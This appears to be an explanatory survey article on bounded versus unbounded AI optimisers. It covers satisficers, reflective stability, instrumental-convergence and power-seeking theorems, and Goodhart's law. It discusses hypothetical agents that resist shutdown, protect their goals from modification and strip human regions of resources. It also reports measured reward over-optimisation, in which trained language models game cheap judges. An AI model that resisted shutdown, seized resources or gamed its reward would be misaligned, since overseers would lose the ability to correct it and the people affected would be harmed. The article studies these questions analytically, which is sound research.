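# Must a stable general AI be bounded? The arguments about unbounded optimisers, open-ended agents and safety

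## What do "bounded" and "stable" mean for an AI system?

A general AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), can learn and reason across most of the fields people work in. A narrow AI handles one field, such as chess. Some AI safety researchers argue that nobody can make a general AI reliably safe if it pursues a goal without limit or keeps learning and rewriting itself indefinitely. In their view, any stable general AI must be bounded, meaning that its designers must limit its aims, its powers or its freedom to change.

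The arguments come from decision theory, research on machine learning failures, and theorems about what anyone can prove about a computer program. Writers in these fields mean quite different things by "bounded" and "stable", and an argument that holds for one meaning often fails for another.

### An order for 1,000 paperclips

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to produce 1,000 paperclips by Friday. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent as a physical entity that we view in terms of its perceptions and actions. Formally, it is a function from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. The paperclip agent's perceptions might be camera images and stock counts, and its actions might be purchases, machine settings and emails.

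A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can rank outcomes. A simple one for this order gives 1 if the warehouse holds at least 1,000 paperclips on Friday and 0 if it does not. Since the agent cannot be certain what a plan will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of a plan = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the plan) × (utility of the outcome)

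With a utility of 1 or 0, this sum is the probability that the plan fills the order. A plan with a 99% chance of success scores 0.99, and one with a 97% chance scores 0.97. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, no matter how small the margin or how much harm the plan does to things the utility function leaves out.

If the function instead counts every paperclip in existence, the result is the paperclip maximiser of a well-known thought experiment. *preference stability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It is an unbounded optimiser because more paperclips are always better, with no stopping point.

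The company wants a satisfied customer, a reasonable bill and no legal trouble. The camera's count of paperclips is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for these goals. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search or a training process selects for high proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines this precisely for training by ranking all the models that training could produce by proxy score and keeping only the top fraction α. A smaller α means stronger pressure. Pressure also increases when a search selects from more plans. The highest-scoring of ten plans for the order is probably an ordinary production schedule, but the highest-scoring of ten million may be a way to fool the camera. This tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real goal under pressure is called Goodhart's law.

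### Six places to put a limit

The company could limit its agent in at least six ways, and each leaves something else open.

| What has the limit | The paperclip order under that limit | What may still have none |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the utility function | No outcome scores above 1 | Effort spent on raising the chance of a 1 |
| Goal | 1,000 paperclips by Friday, and no credit for more | Resources used to get them |
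| Optimisation pressure | The agent takes the first plan with a 95% chance of success | Damage done by that plan |
| Effects on the world | The agent loses points for changes the order does not require | The time and thought it spends on the order |
| Capabilities or domain | The agent controls one wire-bending machine and has no internet access | The number of paperclips it aims at |
| Time or self-modification | The agent runs until Friday and cannot edit its own code | What it does before Friday |

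Neither a capped utility nor a finite goal (the first two rows) guarantees that the agent will finish and stop, though both seem to. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why with the broomstick from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. A cauldron at least 90% full is worth 1, and nothing is worth more. But the broomstick's camera may be faulty, or its memory corrupt, so the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1. Another bucket of water always raises that probability slightly. The broomstick therefore has an endless series of plans, each slightly better and more laborious than the last, and a maximiser takes the most laborious one it can manage.

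The paperclip agent is in the same position. Suppose a first count leaves a 1% chance of error, a second count cuts it to 0.1%, and a spare batch under separate guard cuts it to 0.01%. Each gain is smaller than the last but still above zero, so a maximiser with nothing else in its utility function has no reason to stop.

Changing the decision rule helps. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, say 0.95. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Russell and Subramanian describe his designs as deliberating until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". A satisficing broomstick can fill the cauldron and stop. Arbital describes this as a properly limited task, "so far as we know", but lists what the rule still permits. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with high probability, so the satisficer may do that. It may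 also destroy the world after 1 pm, since nothing after 1 pm counts towards its utility. And a component inside the agent, such as one that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible", may have no stopping point.

An AI system can also have an unbounded goal but limited effects. For example, a true paperclip maximiser would have only small effects if it controlled a single wire-bending machine and had no link to the outside. This arrangement is safe for as long as the system stays isolated.

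Some limits restrict an agent's goals and others restrict its abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats a limited task and low impact as hybrids of the two. *Low impact*, also from Arbital, describes an agent that tries to avoid large side effects in general, so it fills the cauldron while changing as little else as it can. A design proposal called Bounded AI combines several rows of the table. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz asks for systems that can have large effects inside a chosen domain, obey constraints there, and have little effect outside it. He gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing example. He calls a system unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. Even quite a weak system might therefore count as unbounded, if its developers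 cannot show how weak it is.

Russell and Subramanian's term "bounded optimality" uses "bounded" in a different sense. It describes an agent that behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. They proposed it because no real machine can be perfectly rational. A chess program that eventually finds the right move is no use if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so they ask which of the programs a given machine can run does best in its environment. This limit comes from the hardware and has nothing to do with safety. A bounded-optimal paperclip maximiser makes as many paperclips as its processor allows, and would make more with a better one.

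### Does an AI have one fixed goal?

Everything so far assumes that the agent has one goal and keeps it. The blogger nostalgebraist spelled out this assumption in order to question it in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). According to him, much writing on AI alignment describes a general AI as having a single final goal that is a fixed part of its structure. An outermost loop, which he calls a "wrapper", steers everything towards that goal. The wrapper selects which skills to use and when, such as planning, proving theorems or reading people. These skills run inside the wrapper, and nothing that happens there can change the goal.

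He points out that people's goals change over the years, and that they often welcome the change, yet humans outstripped the other apes. Their general skills serve whatever goal they have at the time. He also finds a gap in the usual defence of the assumption. An agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but this does not explain why training would produce such an agent.

Defenders reply that shifting goals are wasteful. An agent that makes paperclips on Monday and melts them down on Tuesday achieves little of either goal, so it has a reason to settle on a compromise and keep it. A commenter on the nostalgebraist post described this view as a "gravitational attraction" towards fixed goals, and thought the pull was tiny, if it exists, because what an AI learns depends heavily on its training data. Neither side has a decisive case. Humans show that general ability does not require a fixed goal,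 but they cannot edit their own brains, and the defenders' argument is strongest for agents that can edit themselves.

Maier and colleagues note that developers train general-purpose models in several stages, each with its own objective, and that the result is a blend of partly conflicting aims. It is hard to say what such a model's utility function would be. This matters for the argument about bounds because claims about what a maximiser would do require an agent with something close to a fixed goal, while claims about the effects of heavy training require only a training process that keeps optimising for a proxy.

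### Four kinds of stability

The most basic kind of stability is consistency of choice. An agent that prefers steel paperclips to copper ones, copper to plastic, and plastic to steel would pay a cent for each swap and end up with the paperclips it started with, three cents poorer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the conditions under which an agent's choices among gambles fit a utility function, and circular preferences violate them. Maier and colleagues cite experiments finding that people systematically violate them too. Consistent preferences need not be permanent, since an agent could have one consistent set today and a different one next year.

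Reflective stability concerns whether an agent's goals last. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when building a successor or rewriting its own code, it would only build something that thinks the same way in that respect. The usual illustration, which *preference stability* also uses, is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he now opposes. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill against paperclips on the same grounds. A satisficer is less stable, because it would approve of building another satisficer but may equally approve of building a maximiser, which would also be good enough. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) proposes one set of higher-level goals to keep a self-modifying system's aims stable and another to let them change at a controlled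 pace.

Engineers have reason to care about a third property, which is whether behaviour stays acceptable as the system gets stronger. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant says a design should not depend on the system's power staying below some level. Tests on a weak system may not reveal this dependence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that a proxy can show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail once optimisation is strong enough to reach unfamiliar territory. Garrabrant allows that developers might knowingly build a system that is safe only up to a certain strength, and anyone who relies on a cap on capabilities is making that choice.

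The last kind of stability is whether a proof that the system is safe today will still hold after the next update. Mateusz raises a similar question when he asks how likely a system is to drift out of the safe range, either because it learns or modifies itself or because people change it or move it to a new setting. For systems that improve themselves, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The chance of accepting a dangerous change has to fall fast enough that the total risk stays finite, while useful changes keep passing.

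These properties can conflict. A paperclip maximiser has consistent preferences and protects its goal, so it is stable in the first two senses, yet it is the field's standard example of a disaster. A satisficer, which limits how hard it optimises, might rewrite itself into something else. So if "stable" means that goals persist, a limit on optimisation can make an agent less stable. The claim that a stable general AI must be bounded is much more plausible if "stable" means that its behaviour stays acceptable as its power grows, or that a guarantee about it lasts.

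### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that limits make safety easier. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* compares an AI that carries out a series of limited orders with a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. The limited AI can check with its user before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the job. It also requires a description of only one safe task, whereas a sovereign would need a description of everything people value. The page describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the discussion below the page, a critic objects that the restriction adds little safety and soon makes the AI impractical, because it must consult people on every medium-term or long-term decision. His opponent thinks it more likely than not that the sovereign is much harder to build, but gives some probability to most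 of the difficulty being common to both.

A middle version holds that no known method makes an unbounded system safe. Maier and colleagues argue that a "principled limit" on the optimisation of general-purpose AI is necessary, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Developers could impose the limit by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. Despite the word "necessary", much of the argument rests on ignorance rather than a law of nature, so the case for a precautionary limit would weaken if someone found a way to predict when the harm begins. They try to rule this out by arguing that what people really want cannot be expressed in mathematics at all.

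The strong version is that no such method can exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out, premise by premise, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's case that permanent control of a superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues mathematically that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and that such a system is no longer general. His theorems concern certification procedures that must work for every program. A system can be safe even if no one can certify it, and it may be possible to prove that one purpose-built system is safe even though no universal test exists.

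All three versions concern whether limits are necessary or helpful, not whether they are sufficient. The example of the satisficer that floods the workshop shows that one limit alone may not be enough. Mateusz, who favours bounded systems, says that a bound on capabilities does not by itself make a system robustly safe.

Anyone who claims that a stable general AI must be bounded also has to specify which limit they mean. Every physical computer has finite memory and speed, so every AI is bounded in some sense, even a paperclip maximiser with vast computing power. The argument from Goodhart's law supports a limit on optimisation pressure, and the argument from uncertifiable self-modification supports a limit on self-modification, but neither supports capping the utility function at 1.

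## Why would an agent with an unlimited goal seek power and resist being stopped?

A paperclip maximiser's utility function counts only paperclips. But the agent has reason to acquire money to buy more wire, and to avoid being switched off, because it would then make no more paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that, for reasons like these, agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money, computing power and their own survival. If the claim is right, an agent can come into conflict with people even though its goal sounds harmless.

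### Five things that help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system that seeks a goal does better if it models its own workings and improves them. In doing so, it would clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and behave more like a rational economic agent. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect their utility function from modification and whatever measures utility from corruption. They would also guard themselves against harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would choose to change their own utility functions.

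The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but avoided the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them. Bostrom describes five things that raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things for that reason.

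An agent with an unlimited goal has reason to survive, because if it still exists next year it can still work towards that goal. It also has reason to keep the goal unchanged, and for software this may matter more than survival. A paperclip maximiser could let its owners scrap its original machine if a copy with the same goal carried on elsewhere. But an agent might sometimes have reason to change what it values. If trading partners would deal only with an agent that verifiably values keeping its promises, it might adopt that value to get the deal.

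Bostrom's next two instrumental goals are better thinking and better technology, and both have drawbacks that can outweigh the benefits. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

The fifth is acquiring resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. Self-replicating space probes would let it reach each additional star system with very few resources, so even a slight benefit could justify the expansion. But Bostrom notes that an agent without such technology, or one competing with equally powerful agents, may find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes.

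### An agent that strips whatever it does not value

Bostrom's argument is informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned it into a model simple enough to prove theorems about. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent has a pool of resources, such as energy, materials or machines, and at each step it allocates them among the regions and acts in each one. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows a feasible strategy that maximises that sum.

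The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent's utility does not depend on a region. If a cheap lunch there would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the extra resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Another theorem covers an agent whose utility does depend on the region. Such an agent still takes resources there if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu, the largest difference that the region's state can make to its utility.

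Their illustration is a universe made of bits. Each region has *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose people live in region *h*. If *h* has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. If *h* has a positive weight, the agent still burns its bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. A large weight leaves *h* with many 1s, which may be of no use to the people there.

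Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two objections. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. But abundant energy elsewhere gives the agent no reason to ignore the energy here. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Other writers argued that intelligent systems would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. The agent in the model trades only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

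The model's inventors acknowledge its weaknesses. Finding the best strategy in any realistic world would take something close to omniscience, so practical systems must approximate it. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's shutdown only crudely.

### Counting the ways to avoid shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed shutdown more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, where systems are trained by reward. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

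The paperclip agent could reach a fork where the left branch leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right branch lets it choose among three other end states: running the wire machine, sorting stock or guarding the warehouse for ever. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the reward of its end state matters. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent chooses shutdown one time in four. With 999 end states on the right, it would choose shutdown only one time in a thousand.

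The random draw simplifies the arithmetic, but the theorem does not need it. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and 6 of these put the 10 on shutdown. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown, which is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour staying on.

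They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

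Seeking power in this sense is not necessarily optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the action that leads to more POWER has only a one-in-three chance of being the best one. In many familiar settings, though, the action that leads to more power is usually also the best one. In Pac-Man, for example, if the rules stay the same and the scoring varies, avoiding the ghosts is better under most reward functions, because death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes open.

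Their results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They point out that trained systems rarely find optimal policies, and that the theorems do not prove a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that agents which give the distant future nearly full weight would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What does an unlimited goal add?

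Neither model requires an unlimited goal. In a world with finitely many states, every reward function has a highest value. If the four rewards above were 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, avoiding shutdown would still be better in the same 18 of 24 cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume finite sets of states throughout. The incentive arises because the agent maximises, and survival and resources give it more options.

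An agent with an unlimited goal never has enough resources. Suppose it has made 1,000 paperclips when the company decides to switch it off. Complying leaves the total at 1,000, while resisting gives it a 10% chance of ending up with a million and a 90% chance of ending up with none. An agent that values every paperclip equally expects 100,000 from resisting and 1,000 from complying, so it resists. An agent whose utility is 1 for 1,000 or more paperclips, and 0 otherwise, already has the maximum utility if it is sure of the count, so resisting would only cut its expected utility to 0.1.

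An unlimited goal also makes it harder to protect other things by giving them weight in the utility function. Suppose the designers make the region where people live worth as much as a billion paperclips. That protects the region only until the agent can make more than a billion extra paperclips by stripping it, and better technology keeps raising the yield. If paperclips can never add more than 1 in total to the agent's utility, and losing the region subtracts 2, stripping the region always lowers the agent's utility.

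Capping an agent's goal can remove some of its incentive to seize resources, but not all of it. Bostrom notes that even an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its work.

### What the theorems leave unproved

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The fact that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking over the world. And an agent whose reward function ranks shutdown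 highest will shut itself down, which is consistent with everything Turner and colleagues prove.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had designed them. In his example, someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would rank something other than helping highest, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her. Turner and colleagues concede that developers try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced system, and that most settings would therefore produce a power-seeker. Thorstad answers that both the difficulty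 and the speculation need to be argued for.

His most original objection varies the fork by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Or perhaps the agent would go in, which would give developers an easy way to make it harmless.

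This is a serious problem for predictions about an agent whose goal nobody knows, because the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. It matters much less for the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is known. Neither shutdown nor Dreamland produces paperclips, so we can predict without any counting that the maximiser will avoid both.

Thorstad makes a similar point about the universe of bits. The designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region a large one, and the agent would then move resources into it. They could also cap the agent's utility, make it averse to risk, or have it ignore plans that people would probably judge catastrophic. One partial reply is that, in the bit model, an agent that gives the human region a large weight still fills it with 1s. Thorstad answers that the theorems do not show that designers would choose such a poor measure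 of what people value. He is right about that, so the dispute depends on how well designers can specify a goal, which neither set of theorems addresses.

Other philosophers have asked how much anyone can predict without knowing an agent's goals. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, whose results suggest we can predict only that an agent will tend to keep its options open, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it has more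 predictive value when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which is the case that most worries the defenders.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that rational agents protect their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it has the old goal before the change and is no longer bound by that goal afterwards. Bostrom's reasoning suggests the reply that the agent, like Gandhi with the pill, judges the change by the goal it has before the change. This reply seems sufficient for a maximiser, which scores a change to its own goal like any other action. The timing problem is harder to dismiss for agents that are rational in some looser sense.

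### Must a capable agent be a maximiser?

Defenders therefore rely heavily on the assumption that capable agents maximise expected utility. One argument for this assumption is that a highly capable AI would not leave itself open to exploitation. An agent with circular preferences, like the one that paid a cent for each swap of paperclips, loses money to any trader who notices them. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the argument in full and concludes that it fails.

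It relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, of which there are four:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if it prefers one option to another, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both does not reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

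To complete the argument, someone would have to show that violating any of the four exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds that nobody has shown this for continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to accept any risk of a warehouse fire, however small, for the sake of better paperclips. It would pay the same penny to avoid a fire risk of 10%, 0.01% or one in a billion. That may be strange, but the penny buys a lower risk of fire, so the agent has not taken a guaranteed loss. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, has argued that the case for completeness also fails, though Bales suspects that it holds for his purposes.

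Bales also doubts that a capable AI would avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Such flaws do damage only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and is able to. Perfect consistency would not protect an AI from fraud, or from traders with better information. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed model of the world, and developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else.

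He allows that the risk of exploitation may still push AI systems towards behaving more like maximisers, especially in the situations they meet most often. This weaker claim would be enough to support some of the defenders' arguments. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a system which only approximates maximisation would probably still strip a region of resources if it could work out how.

But we can predict very little about an agent just from knowing that it is a maximiser, or close to one. Bales points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. An AI that switches itself off whenever its operators ask is maximising a function that gives 1 to doing so and 0 to everything else, and nobody can drain its money by offering it a series of swaps. To show that an agent with consistent choices will resist shutdown, the defenders need a further premise about which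 goals AI systems will end up with.

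## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimised ever harder?

Under Goodhart's law, the camera's count becomes a worse guide to what the paperclip company wants as the agent searches harder. How much worse depends on the errors in the count, and some errors do no harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the law with a one-line model:

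proxy score (M) = true goal (G) + error (ξ)

Each plan has a true value G and an error ξ, the amount by which its proxy score exceeds G. Optimising the proxy means discarding every plan that scores below some threshold, then raising the threshold. The important quantity is the average true value of the remaining plans.

### Common small errors and rare huge ones

Suppose the true values of the company's plans follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors independently do the same. Goal and error then contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so a plan that scores 4 owes, on average, 2 to each:

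expected goal, given a score of m = m / 2

Half of every high score is an illusion. Even so, the company always gets better plans by selecting harder.

Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve. Every error is at least 0.1, and the probability that it exceeds any larger number x is (0.1/x)³. Most errors are tiny, but one in 125,000 is above 5, whereas only about one plan in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. A plan that scores above 5 is therefore much more likely to be an ordinary plan with a large camera error than an excellent plan. Because the error is independent of true value, plans with enormous errors are no better on average than other plans.

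| Lowest score accepted | Expected goal with normal errors | Expected goal with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The table averages over all plans that pass the threshold, so the values in the middle column are slightly more than half the threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected goal rises with the threshold and then falls back towards 0, the average for all plans. But up to a threshold of 4, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better one, because its errors are usually very small. A company that tested both proxies with mild selection would therefore choose the one that fails under stronger selection. The failure is also abrupt, since about one plan in 11,000 scores above 4, and a search eight times as selective loses two-thirds of the benefit.

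### From benign to strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes of ever harder selection:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy still tells good plans from bad ones among the top scorers, and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
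- Weak: the expected goal stays below its maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The normal case above is benign. The heavy-tailed case is weak by these definitions, because the goal falls only to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where further optimisation harms the goal, including the heavy-tailed one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several pairs of goal and error distributions. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors instead follow a power law, like the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply to its unoptimised value. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier, and the proxy improves with selection when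 great successes are more common than great errors.

From the power-law results they derive a rule of thumb for how strictly a company can safely select plans using a proxy for its goal. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the company should select no more strictly than the top 49% of plans. A correlation of 0.99 allows the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. But their own calculations show that the rule is far from universal. In one case where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule sets the limit near one plan in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million.

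All of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If it isn't, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst plans have the heaviest-tailed errors, so selection drives the expected value of the goal down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct another in which large errors occur mostly in plans of low value. The goal then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. A developer would therefore need to know which plans tend to have large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

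### What the proxy leaves out

Some errors arise because a proxy omits things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommender system that affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts. To represent users' finite attention, the model limits the sum of their squares to 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a utility of 20. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. If no amount can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1.

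The system reduces the attributes its objective omits to their minimum, because it could still convert any remaining diversity into revenue. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two of the four attributes the proxy covered.

They also prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, whichever algorithm is used, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of something is worth less or harder to produce than the last. Second, at least one amount the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough for the harm to have no limit. The recommender's loss stops at 14.1 because its amounts cannot fall below zero.

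Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is for a fixed proxy, and they also describe two ways to avoid the problem. If the system can hold constant everything the proxy omits, gains on the proxy are real gains. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time rewarding what they currently care about most. Replacing it guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not obstruct the updates.

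A proxy that includes everything people value can still fail if it also rewards an intermediate step. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, then must spend a very long time in a state that gives no reward. The proxy's only error is to add a reward of M/20 for every moment spent at a useful halfway point. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the halfway point forever. Similarly, a company that gave its paperclip-making agent a small reward for keeping wire in stock could end up with a warehouse full of wire.

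### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model against a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of too much of this training. They used one fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained the language model on an imperfect imitation of it. They tracked the language model's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how much its probabilities for different answers had changed. The gold score first rose with the square root of this divergence, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), but beyond a certain divergence it stalled or fell.

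Newer measurements show the same rise and fall when an AI judge marks answers against a list of criteria, now a standard way to train models on tasks without a single right answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions marked by a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one that costs 20 times as much graded the model's answers to questions it had not been trained on. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The size of the decline varied greatly between tasks. Late in training, the stronger judge's score on the medical questions averaged only about 3 points below its peak, but on science questions it had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

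The stronger judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, though a bias that changed as the model changed could. As a partial remedy, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single trick would always raise the score. On the science questions, this reduced the 21.5-point fall to 18.0 points with 30% dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped.

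True performance can also start to fall almost as soon as optimisation begins. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about law. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The model had barely moved from its starting point by then, with a KL divergence of about 0.007. By the end of the run, it cited more sources and used more legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

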